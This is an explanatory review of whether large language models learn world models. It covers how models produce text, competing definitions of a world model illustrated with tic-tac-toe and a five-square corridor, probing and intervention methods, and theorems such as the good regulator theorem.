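# World Models in Large Language Models: Definitions, Tests and Evidence

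## Background: predicting text and modelling the world

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a very large collection of writing until it is good at predicting what comes next. The trained program can answer questions, write software and play board games, although nobody gave it a list of facts or a board. Researchers disagree about how it does this. Some hold that the network has acquired world models. A world model is an organised grasp of how some domain is arranged or changes, which a system uses to answer or act. Others hold that the network has picked up surface patterns, which are regularities in the wording or format of text that help prediction without tracking what the text is about. Both could be true of one network, which might have a world model for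 chess and use surface patterns for tax law. Researchers therefore usually have to examine each domain separately, and it is hard to tell a world model from surface patterns.

### How a language model produces text

Before text reaches the network, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The splits need not follow meaning. For example, one common tokenizer divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, takes in 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

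The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed afterwards.

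The network uses its final activations to compute a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. It depends only on tokens and their probabilities, so a false sentence in the training data counts as much as a true one.

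The program writes by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers of chat systems train the network further on examples of instructions and good responses, on human ratings of its answers, and on problems where it writes out intermediate steps before answering. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of the first stage of training, but it leaves out the later stages.

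### Two programs that play tic-tac-toe

Suppose two programs play tic-tac-toe and never lose. Each always moves first, receives the list of moves so far, and returns its next move. One is a lookup table with a stored reply for every list that can arise. The opponent chooses from eight squares, then six, then four, then two, so the table needs at most 1 + 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 633 rows, and fewer once we exclude games that end early in a win. The other program keeps a three-by-three grid in memory, marks each move on it, and searches ahead for a move that cannot lose. If the table's author copied its replies from the second program, the two play identically in every legal game, so win rates cannot distinguish them.

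Only the second program tracks the state, meaning the facts about a domain at a given moment that determine what can happen next. In this game, the state is what each square holds and whose turn it is. When two different orders of moves lead to the same position, the board-tracking program treats them as the same. The table has a separate row for each order, and the rows agree only because someone filled them in consistently. If a new rule puts one corner off limits, the tracker's programmer can mark that square as taken without changing anything else, but the table has no rows for the new game. An input like this is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the examples on which a model was trained.

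A language model cannot be a plain table, though older n-gram models came closer to one. Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these models worked from counts of word sequences in a body of text, and that the sequences had to be short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, so almost any long prompt is new. By Millière and Buckner's figures, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it has no room to keep all of that text word for word and must generalise somehow.

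A model that generalises does not necessarily do so by tracking states. It could instead use a simpler method, a large collection of partial rules such as "if the opponent opens in a corner, take the centre", which together cover most games and conflict in a few. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) calls these collections "bags of heuristics". Networks can also memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of items, even though the labels were random and followed no principle.

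Researchers have found a language model scoring well on a test by relying on surface patterns. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the test, which pairs a short argument with two statements and asks which statement fits it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony." BERT, an early Google model, scored almost as well as humans. A research group then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When they altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly that of random guessing.

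Systems that don't process text can have the same weakness. In her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that played the video game Breakout with apparent skill until researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels and its play collapsed. BERT and the Breakout player are old and small by present standards. Their failures show that a system can score highly while relying on surface patterns, but it remains unclear how much current systems do so.

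### From mental models to "stochastic parrots"

The idea of an inner model predates large language models. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works in three steps: a person translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction or an action. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before acting, as an engineer can test a bridge design without sending a train over it. For Craik, a model was any physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations in a way that matches the height of the tide, though it looks nothing like the sea.

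Craik noted that a model need not look like its object, so we should not expect to find a picture of a board inside a network. He also noted that every working model breaks down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates. One failure is therefore poor evidence that a language model has no world model.

Psychologists soon looked for such models in behaviour. Edward Tolman reported in 1948 that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result alongside Craik's proposal. Early AI researchers built their models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a simulated table of blocks, but the approach did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on explicit world models. Language models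 raised the question again, but nobody had built a world model into them, so if they had one, training on text had produced it.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a language model's output is not grounded in an intention to communicate or in any model of the world. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers find the output coherent because people are disposed to read meaning into fluent language, whatever its source.

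Their first ground was experimental evidence that a model's apparent understanding disappears when researchers remove misleading cues from language tests, as they did with BERT. This is good evidence about the systems tested. Their second ground was meant to apply to any system trained this way. They argued that a language is a pairing of form and meaning, and that the training data contain only form, so the model has no access to meaning.

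The second argument looks less secure when applied to tic-tac-toe. A list of moves is also pure form, yet the moves that can come next depend on the board, so a learner could in principle work out a grid from enough lists. Bender and colleagues could answer that a grid is still not meaning, and that a program with a grid still has no communicative intent. They may be right, but then their charge contains two claims, and the one about world models could be false even if the one about communicative intent is true.

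Later writers disputed the inference that a model trained on a simple task must process text in a simple way. Millière and Buckner call it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system lacks a capacity merely because it can also be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers hitting strings, but it still produces harmony. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, in which the simple objectives of surviving and reproducing led to territorial defence and social bonds. Both replies counter an argument against world models in language models, but they do not provide evidence that any particular model has one.

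Opinion in the field was almost evenly divided. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether some generative model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents had also predicted their colleagues' answers, and their average guess of 49% was close to the result. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had access to images or other kinds of data.

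The even split deserves some caution. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should, so two respondents who agreed about how the models work could give opposite answers. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the results cover the 327 who were active researchers, about 5% of those eligible (Mitchell and Krakauer's summary gives the larger number). In the United States 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association. Agreement might well have been below half in a sample that matched the membership. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

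Another of the survey's questions, more relevant today, asked whether text-only tests could measure how far a model understands language. Only 36% agreed that they could. Some respondents evidently believed that a model might learn things from text that such tests could not measure.

### Three levels of evidence

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish the behavioural level (what a model does), the representational level (what its activations encode) and the mechanistic level (what it causally uses). The tic-tac-toe programs show why all three matter.

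Behaviour is the easiest to study, since anyone who can send a prompt can test it. But a large enough lookup table can pass any finite set of behavioural tests. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this in 1981 with an imaginary machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that converses like an adult by retrieving answers a huge team had prepared in advance. Most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent. Good behavioural tests therefore use situations that the training data are unlikely to have covered, because a table is very unlikely to contain the right answers for them. Failures are also ambiguous, because a game-playing program can track the board perfectly and still lose if it chooses moves badly or makes mistakes with the notation.

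To find out what a model encodes, researchers train a probe, a simple function that reads a fact, such as the content of one square on a game board, from the model's activations. The probe is kept simple because a powerful one could learn to work out the board itself, even from just the list of moves, so its success would not show that the model encodes the board. One common check is to train the same probe on a network with random parameters and see how much worse it does.

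Even a clear probe result does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A third program could keep an accurate grid but take every move from the table. It would play perfectly, and a probe would find the board, but the grid would not affect its moves. Researchers can detect this with an intervention, in which they deliberately change activations to see whether the output changes as they predicted. If they change an X in the grid to an O, a program that uses its grid will choose its move for the altered position, while the third program will play as before. Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) illustrates this test with a crow that uses birdseed on a windowsill to keep track of a game, and reports trying it on a network trained on records of the board game Othello.

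The scheme also applies to ordinary language. Van Duijn and colleagues use a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is out. A tester can ask the model where Maxi will look. The tester can also use a probe to check whether the activations encode where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. If changing the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer "green", the model probably uses that encoded belief to answer.

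Evidence of causal use is the strongest of the three and the scarcest. It requires access to a model's parameters, so most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks. The exceptions are studies that developers run on their own large systems, which outsiders have trouble repeating. Van Duijn and colleagues find that evidence from inside networks is stronger for world models than for any other mental capacity they review, but only in limited domains such as game boards. The best-supported findings therefore tend to concern systems quite unlike the ones people use in everyday life.

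The sections below therefore group the evidence by how researchers obtained it: by proof, by rewording questions, by examining a network's internals, by checking its output against a known map or rule book, by training it on something new, or by testing current models on unfamiliar problems. Researchers use several definitions of a world model, which differ in how much a system must show at each level to qualify.

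## Competing definitions of a world model

Panellists at the first World Models Workshop, part of the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, gave substantially different answers to the question "What do you mean by a world model?", according to the blog post *world models*. They disagreed even though the panel included Jürgen Schmidhuber and David Ha, whose joint work in 2018 had revived the idea. A system can meet one definition and fail another, so two people can agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about whether the system has a world model.

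Definitions of a world model differ first in which questions the model can be used to answer. Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, with the solar system as its example. The lowest level is a lookup table, like the one for tic-tac-toe. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both, but it doesn't help work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. That requires a simulator that computes gravity.

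A much smaller world makes the definitions easier to compare. A counter starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Each step is drawn at random from the available moves: one square left (L), one square right (R) or staying put (S). Walls at both ends prevent L on square 1 and R on square 5. A language model learns to predict the next letter from records of these walks, such as RSLLR, which contain no square numbers. The state is the square the counter is on, since that alone determines which letters can follow.

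### Simulators

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A world model is a simulator of the agent's surroundings. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the usage to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which a separate module predicted the next input from earlier inputs and actions. In the narrow sense they describe, a world model has two parts. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action. The reward predictor R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each possible reward, given the same information. The agent plans by simulating sequences of actions and comparing the predicted results before it acts.

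Often the agent cannot see the whole state and must infer it from what it has observed and done so far. In the corridor, for example, a model given RSLLR must work out that the counter is on square 3 before it can predict that R leads to square 4. To pass, the model must give the right next square for the thirteen legal pairs of square and move, and rule out the other two, which run into a wall. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the task. Zidan and colleagues cite MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules, using a learned model that predicted only what its planning needed.

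Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that every language model already has this form. In this account, the states are all possible sequences of tokens, and an action is the choice of the next token. The transition function adds the chosen token to the text. The language model is the policy, which chooses the actions. In the corridor, the state RSL and the action L give the new state RSLL.

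This is correct, but it is equally true of a program that prints letters at random. Adding a letter to a string requires no knowledge of squares or walls. The strings RL and LR both bring the counter back to square 3, but they count as different states because the texts differ. Dubois concedes that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy, and he calls language models a "degenerate special case" of world models. He uses this to argue against Yann LeCun, who treats token prediction and world modelling as rival approaches. Dubois thinks developers could move from one to the other in steps. His evidence that language models track anything beyond text comes from studies of their activations.

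We therefore cannot tell from the form alone whether a model has learned the corridor. A useful version must specify states or observations from the domain, so that the model's predictions about them can be wrong. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that meets this requirement. The model receives the history of an agent's interactions with a software environment and the agent's latest action, and predicts what the environment will return. In a terminal, for example, it would predict the text that appears after a command. During training, the target is the environment's actual response.

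*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model that predicts each token from the preceding ones can learn either to simulate or to choose actions, depending on how the data are ordered. Suppose the corridor records alternated squares and moves, as in 3 R 4 L 3. A model predicting the number after a move would be simulating the corridor, and the same model predicting the move after a number would be acting as a policy. The original records contain only moves, so the model never has to name a square. If it tracks the square anyway, it must do so internally.

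### Representations inside the network

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model by what a network represents. The model doesn't have to predict the effects of actions, so a map on Andreas's scale is enough. A network doesn't qualify just by performing perfectly, since a lookup table can do that too.

They express the definition as a diagram of spaces connected by arrows. An observation process α turns the world W into input data X, as a camera turns a living room into pixels. The network then turns X into an output Y in two stages. The first, f₁, maps the input to the activations Z partway through the network, and the second, f₂, maps those activations to the output.

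The world model, M, is a simplified version of W, and two more arrows lead to it. One is a function φ₁ that goes directly from the world to M, as when someone looks at a living room and marks a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The other is a function g that reads M from the activations, which is the job of a probe. The activations contain a world model if both routes from W to M give the same result:

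φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means that we apply the function on the right first. In words, looking at the room and marking the robot's position on the plan gives the same point as photographing the room, running the photograph through the first part of the network, and applying the probe to the result.

Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Without this restriction, we could pick any g, call its output M, and define φ₁ to match, so every network would have a world model. Researchers usually choose a linear function for g, which is a weighted sum of the activations. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁ when W is the real world. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand and describe, but admit this is vague.

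Their main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best methods of the time. Here W contains the reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, X is the text, and M is the writer's sentiment. A human labeller supplies φ₁, and g reads the value of that neuron.

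The basic definition admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. They call a world model "learned" if no comparably simple function can read M directly from the input. This excludes cases in which the data already contain the model and the network only passes it on. For example, if one character in each review had revealed the sentiment, a neuron with the same information would not have been evidence that the network had learned to work out the sentiment.

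Inputs that already contain the structure a network seems to have learned are more common than one might expect. Counts of which words occur near each other roughly encode which capital belongs to which country. Researchers have found that the activations of language models encode the locations of real places, but Li and colleagues say that more work is needed to show that this is a learned world model. They also cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change over time. If a system has n variables, under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct how the whole system behaves. A network trained on such readings could seem to have discovered the system when the input already contained it.

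Li and colleagues call a world model emergent if no simple function can recover M from the output. This differs from the common use of "emergent" to describe an ability that appears suddenly during training. Their definition excludes cases in which the task itself requires the world model. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment, so finding that representation is unsurprising. Radford's network, by contrast, represented sentiment although it was trained only to predict characters.

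The causal condition excludes information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the output, like the grid in the tic-tac-toe program that took all its moves from a table. It adds another space, A, to the diagram to represent some simplified aspect of the output, such as whether the generated text sounds pleased. Reading M from the activations and predicting A from it must give the same answer as letting the network finish its computation and judging A from the output. A must also vary from case to case, because a constant would be trivial to predict.

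Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's value while the network generated text. The network produced negative text when the value was zero and positive text when it was one. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but they find its results unclear. The neuron is not "causally complete" anyway, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever find a causally complete world model in ChatGPT.

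Finally, a world model may be local, with equations that hold only for part of the world. This loosens the definition but also guards against overgeneralising. For example, an experiment on product reviews gives no reason to think that the neuron tracks writers' feelings in other kinds of text. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also allow the two routes to agree only approximately, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour and surface patterns may explain the rest.

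In the corridor, M is the number of the square. To pass, a network must have activations from which a simple probe can read that number, and changing the encoded square from 3 to 5 must make the network stop predicting R. The emergent condition holds because the output shows when the counter is at either end but doesn't distinguish squares 2, 3 and 4, where all three letters are equally likely.

The learned condition fails because the square is always 3 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, so a weighted sum of the input gives the answer whatever the network does. A small change to the world fixes this. The counter can now push against a wall without moving, and when it does, the record gets a B, for "bump", after the R or L. RRRB then leaves the counter on square 5, and LLLB leaves it on square 1. A weighted sum would have to subtract one for the B in the first string and add one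 for the B in the second, which is impossible. So whether a network has a learned world model can depend on how the data are written down, as well as on the network.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) offers a related definition, in which a network learns a world model when it approximately reverses the process that generated the data, recovering the hidden variables from the data they produced. In the corridor, we know the hidden variable is the square because we designed the corridor. For ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the hidden variables or their values.

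### Worldly and instrumental knowledge

A probe can show that a network encodes which square the counter is on without showing that the network represents how the squares are connected. Such structure is central to how Yildirim and Paul (2023) define a world model in *From task structures to world models*, which asks in what sense a language model knows anything. They define a world model as a representation of real entities and processes that preserves their structure, captures causes at an abstract level, and is efficient to compute with. In their view, someone has worldly knowledge of a fact only if they use a world model to grasp what the fact is about.

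Yildirim and Paul grant language models a different kind of knowledge, which they call instrumental. In the 2023 version, they define it as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of what it can do, such as answering a wide range of questions well. In the published article, Yildirim and Paul (2024) reworded this as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. They use machine translation to show how far such knowledge might go by itself. A program could learn how phrases in two languages correspond, and translate well, with little or no knowledge of the physical things the phrases describe.

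Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with a small experiment. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. In all ten runs it chose the ball on the box, which they considered correct. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten runs. The two questions describe the same physical situation, so a system that answered by imagining the objects should have treated them alike. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, a method that works less well for rarer phrases. Ten runs on a single pair of questions cannot establish this, and the result is weak evidence about later models, but the same design could be used to test any model.

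They also treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree. A rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, while predicting its exact path takes a finer, more demanding one. They expect a language model to acquire detailed structure only where tasks common in training required it. On this view, a model could have a crude representation of the corridor that is good enough for most questions but leads to mistakes near the walls.

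To have worldly knowledge of the corridor, a system needs an internal code for each square and a rule for updating it that matches the real moves. Updating the code for square 3 with R must give the code for square 4, and updating that with L must give the code for square 3 again. The codes can be anything. In symbols, code(T(s, a)) = update(code(s), a) for every square s and legal move a. The system must also use these codes when it answers questions. A system with only instrumental knowledge might have learned that "one step right, then one step left" usually goes with "back where it started". It would answer a question about those two steps correctly but could still fail on an unusual series of steps that also ends on square 3.

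### Definitions based on behaviour

Three other definitions rely only on what a model does. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) says that a model has a world model if equivalent prompts produce the same distribution of answers and prompts with different intents produce different distributions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the domain as a finite automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for which symbols each state allows and which state comes next. A model recovers the automaton if it can generate all the valid sequences and no others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks at a model's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when a few examples fit several rules, and requires that the rules it adopts depend on the state.

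The first of these requires the corridor model to be able to answer questions in words. It must give the same answers, with the same frequencies, to "Where is the counter after two moves right?" and "The counter goes right twice. Which square is it on?", and different answers to a question about one move right. Kunievsky and Evans do not require the answers to be correct.

To recover the automaton, the model must give L, R and S a real chance of coming next on the three middle squares, and never produce L on square 1 or R on square 5. A model that always predicts S makes no illegal moves, but it fails because it never generates the other legal walks.

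The inductive-bias definition concerns how a model learns a new task. Suppose someone paints some of the squares red and gives the model a few walks, each labelled with the colour of the square it ends on. The strings L, SL and LRL all end on square 2, so the model should give all three the same colour, even if it has seen only one of them labelled. Across many such colourings, it should also learn to give different squares different colours when the examples require it. A model that treated squares 2, 3 and 4 as the same square because they allow the same moves would fail.

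A system can satisfy some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose a model learned from a corridor that had a sixth square on the right, and someone later built a wall between squares 5 and 6. The model gives the same answer however we word a question, so it satisfies Kunievsky and Evans's definition. It can also pass the painting test, because it sorts every legal walk by the correct square. But it still allows R on square 5. Because of that one error among the fifteen pairs of square and move, it is not an exact simulator of the present corridor. It also fails to recover the automaton, because it can generate RRR.

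A lookup table produces the reverse result. Suppose it stores the permitted next letters for every legal string of up to nine moves, including the empty string. It then needs 16,636 rows, while a program that tracks the square needs only five. The table generates exactly the legal walks of up to ten moves, so it satisfies the automaton definition within that limit. But nothing in it represents a square, and a probe could recover the square only by memorising the table. The table also fails the painting test, because adding a colour to the row for L does not change the row for SL.

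A network that counts as a world model in reinforcement learning, where the term originated, may not count as one under the other definitions. Li and colleagues note that the kind of network Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model may predict what happens next without containing a world model as Li and colleagues define it.

The table below compares the definitions, using the original five-square corridor for most of the examples of failure.

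| Definition | What researchers measure | What they must know beforehand | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The predicted next state or observation after an action | The true next state, or what the environment really returned | A wrong prediction, such as square 6 after R on square 5 |
| Internal representation | Whether a simple probe can read the state from the activations, and whether changing the state there changes the output | Which facts to look for and their true values; access to the activations | The probe works equally well on the raw input, or the output stays the same after the change |
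| Worldly knowledge | Whether the system answers by using a representation with the same structure as the domain | How the domain is structured, and ideally which wordings were common in training | Correct answers about a ball and a box, but wrong ones about a sphere and a cube |
| Invariance over equivalent prompts | How answers vary with wording and with intent | Which prompts have the same intent; correct answers are unnecessary | Different answers to two wordings of one question, or the same answers to questions with different intents |
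| Automaton recovery | Which sequences the model can generate | The full set of states and rules | The model can generate RRR, or can never generate a legal walk such as RRL |
| Inductive bias | How the model extends a few examples of a new task | Which inputs lead to the same state; a way to teach the model new tasks | Different colours for L and SL, or squares 2, 3 and 4 always treated as one |

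## Theory: whether good prediction requires a world model

Researchers have to test one system at a time to apply any of these definitions. A proof could save much of that work by showing that anything that predicts or acts well enough must have a world model of some kind. Several such proofs exist, but most are about agents that choose actions, so we have to check whether their premises also hold for language models. Other theoretical arguments suggest that a system can predict well without a world model.

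### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made the best-known early attempt. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. In one example, a hunter shoots at pheasants that fly past at different angles and in different winds, and has to adjust so that the outcome is always a hit. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the same outcome always occurs. An optimal regulator minimizes H(Z).

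The proof has two steps. Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall, so an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. It might still pick at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but this is needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that the brain must learn by building models of its environment.

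This is a very weak sense of "model", because the regulator may take the same action in every state. If the aim is to keep the corridor counter where it is, a program that always plays S is a perfect regulator, even though it ignores the squares. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to work the state out. Li and colleagues consider the premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The measure of success is also wrong for language models. On square 3, training rewards a model for giving L, R and S a probability of one third each, as in the records, rather than for making one outcome certain.

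*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every regulator in a simple deterministic setting. An observer interprets each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of a certain set of states, and these beliefs must change consistently as the regulator acts and receives signals. Anything that keeps a system within acceptable bounds can be interpreted this way, even a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore a "belief" that never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one by one also fits the theorem, with beliefs that follow the evidence. Because the theorem covers both cases, we can't use it to determine which of them a language model resembles.

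### Beliefs about hidden states

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must store something that deserves to be called a model. The regulator receives information in two parts, and it must store what it needs from the first part before the second part determines which decision it faces. It decides optimally and stores as little as it can. The possible decisions also vary enough that any difference in the probabilities of the hidden states changes the best choice in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to a belief state, which is a list of how probable each hidden state is, given the information so far.

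Text prediction has a similar structure, since many different continuations might follow a prompt. Suppose the corridor counter starts on each square with probability 1/5. If the first letter is R, Bayes's rule gives square 2 a probability of 1/3 and squares 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 2/9 each. Square 2 is more likely because square 1 allows only two moves, which makes R more likely from square 1 than from the others. The correct probability of a second R is then 7/27. After RRRR the counter must be on square 5, so the correct probability of another R is zero. The best possible predictor gives these probabilities, and it can compute them by updating a belief state after each letter.

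The next letter alone does not reveal the whole belief state, because squares 2, 3 and 4 all make the three letters equally likely. But a model that predicts perfectly after every string also fixes the probability of every longer continuation, because we can multiply its predictions together:

P(RRR) = P(R) × P(R | R) × P(R | RR)

This probability is 1/27 from square 2 and zero from square 3, because from there the counter reaches the wall after two moves. A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish strings that end on square 2 from strings that end on square 3 by the time the difference affects the next letter.

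The qualification "at the latest" matters for transformers, the network design behind most language models. A recurrent network carries only a fixed amount of memory from one token to the next, so it must keep track of the square throughout. A transformer can look back at every earlier token through attention, so it could ignore the square until it matters and then count the moves. This access also means that Wentworth's condition on storage fails, because a transformer doesn't have to reduce its prompt to a minimal summary. Perfect prediction therefore determines what the whole network computes, but not which facts a probe will find at a given moment. Small transformers may keep the belief state anyway. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on strings from processes with a few hidden states,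 and a linear probe could read the belief state from their activations.

Real models are also imperfect. If a model gives R a one percent chance on square 5 and splits the rest evenly between L and S, its average penalty there rises by only 0.01. A model can therefore predict almost perfectly and still have the wrong map. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculated how much error a given level of performance allows. An agent bets on one of two opposite outcomes, and its regret δ is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent places the worse bet a share w of the time, then

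δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose δ is 5 percent. If the better bet wins 90 percent of the time, the agent can choose wrongly in at most about 6 percent of cases. If the better bet wins 51 percent of the time, the agent could choose wrongly every time and still keep its regret below 5 percent. Nayebi uses this to show that an agent that cannot see the whole state must remember the differences between histories that call for clearly different bets. It may confuse histories that call for nearly the same bets, or that differ only in ways no bet tests. A language model therefore need not represent a feature of the world that makes no difference to the text.

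### Agents that adapt to change or reach many goals

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind reach stronger conclusions by assuming that the agent can do many different things. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in a world of variables that affect one another, such as diseases and symptoms. Someone changes the world and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent's expected score stays within δ of the best possible after every such change to any variable, and after every random mixture of changes, then we can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions. This model specifies which variables affect which and with what probabilities. Its error is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

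The method finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor labels each patient on a ward as ill or well without examining them, and scores a point for each correct label. We want to know p, the share of patients who are ill. We ask which label the doctor would choose if a random fraction q of the patients had been cured. The share still ill would be (1 − q)p, so a good doctor switches from "ill" to "well" when this falls below one half. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

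The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. This holds for text prediction, because a prediction does not change the text it is about. But the theorem also assumes that the agent does well after changes to any variable that influences its score, including hidden ones, and nobody has a list of these variables for ordinary text. Nothing in the theorem guarantees that training produces such an agent. A learner that only has records of how often things occur together generally cannot tell which causes which, so it could not learn the causal model and therefore could not adapt this well.

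Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the world fixed and vary the goals. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. Suppose an agent controls the corridor counter, and the floor is slippery, so R on square 3 works only 80 percent of the time. We ask the agent to make this move 100 times and let it choose between two goals, having the move work at most k times or having it work more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, and it switches at about k = 80. We can infer the probability of 0.8 from its choices without looking inside it.

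The theorem covers agents that achieve every goal of up to n sub-goals with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one given state to another, and let P̂ be our estimate from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect, and at most 0.10 if it succeeds half as often as a perfect agent. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a good deal if it can pursue long sequences of sub-goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such transitions.

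Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals for the next step, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. This result does not carry over to language models, even though they predict one token at a time, because the agents in the proof output only a choice of action. A language model outputs probabilities, which combine into predictions about long continuations, as in the corridor.

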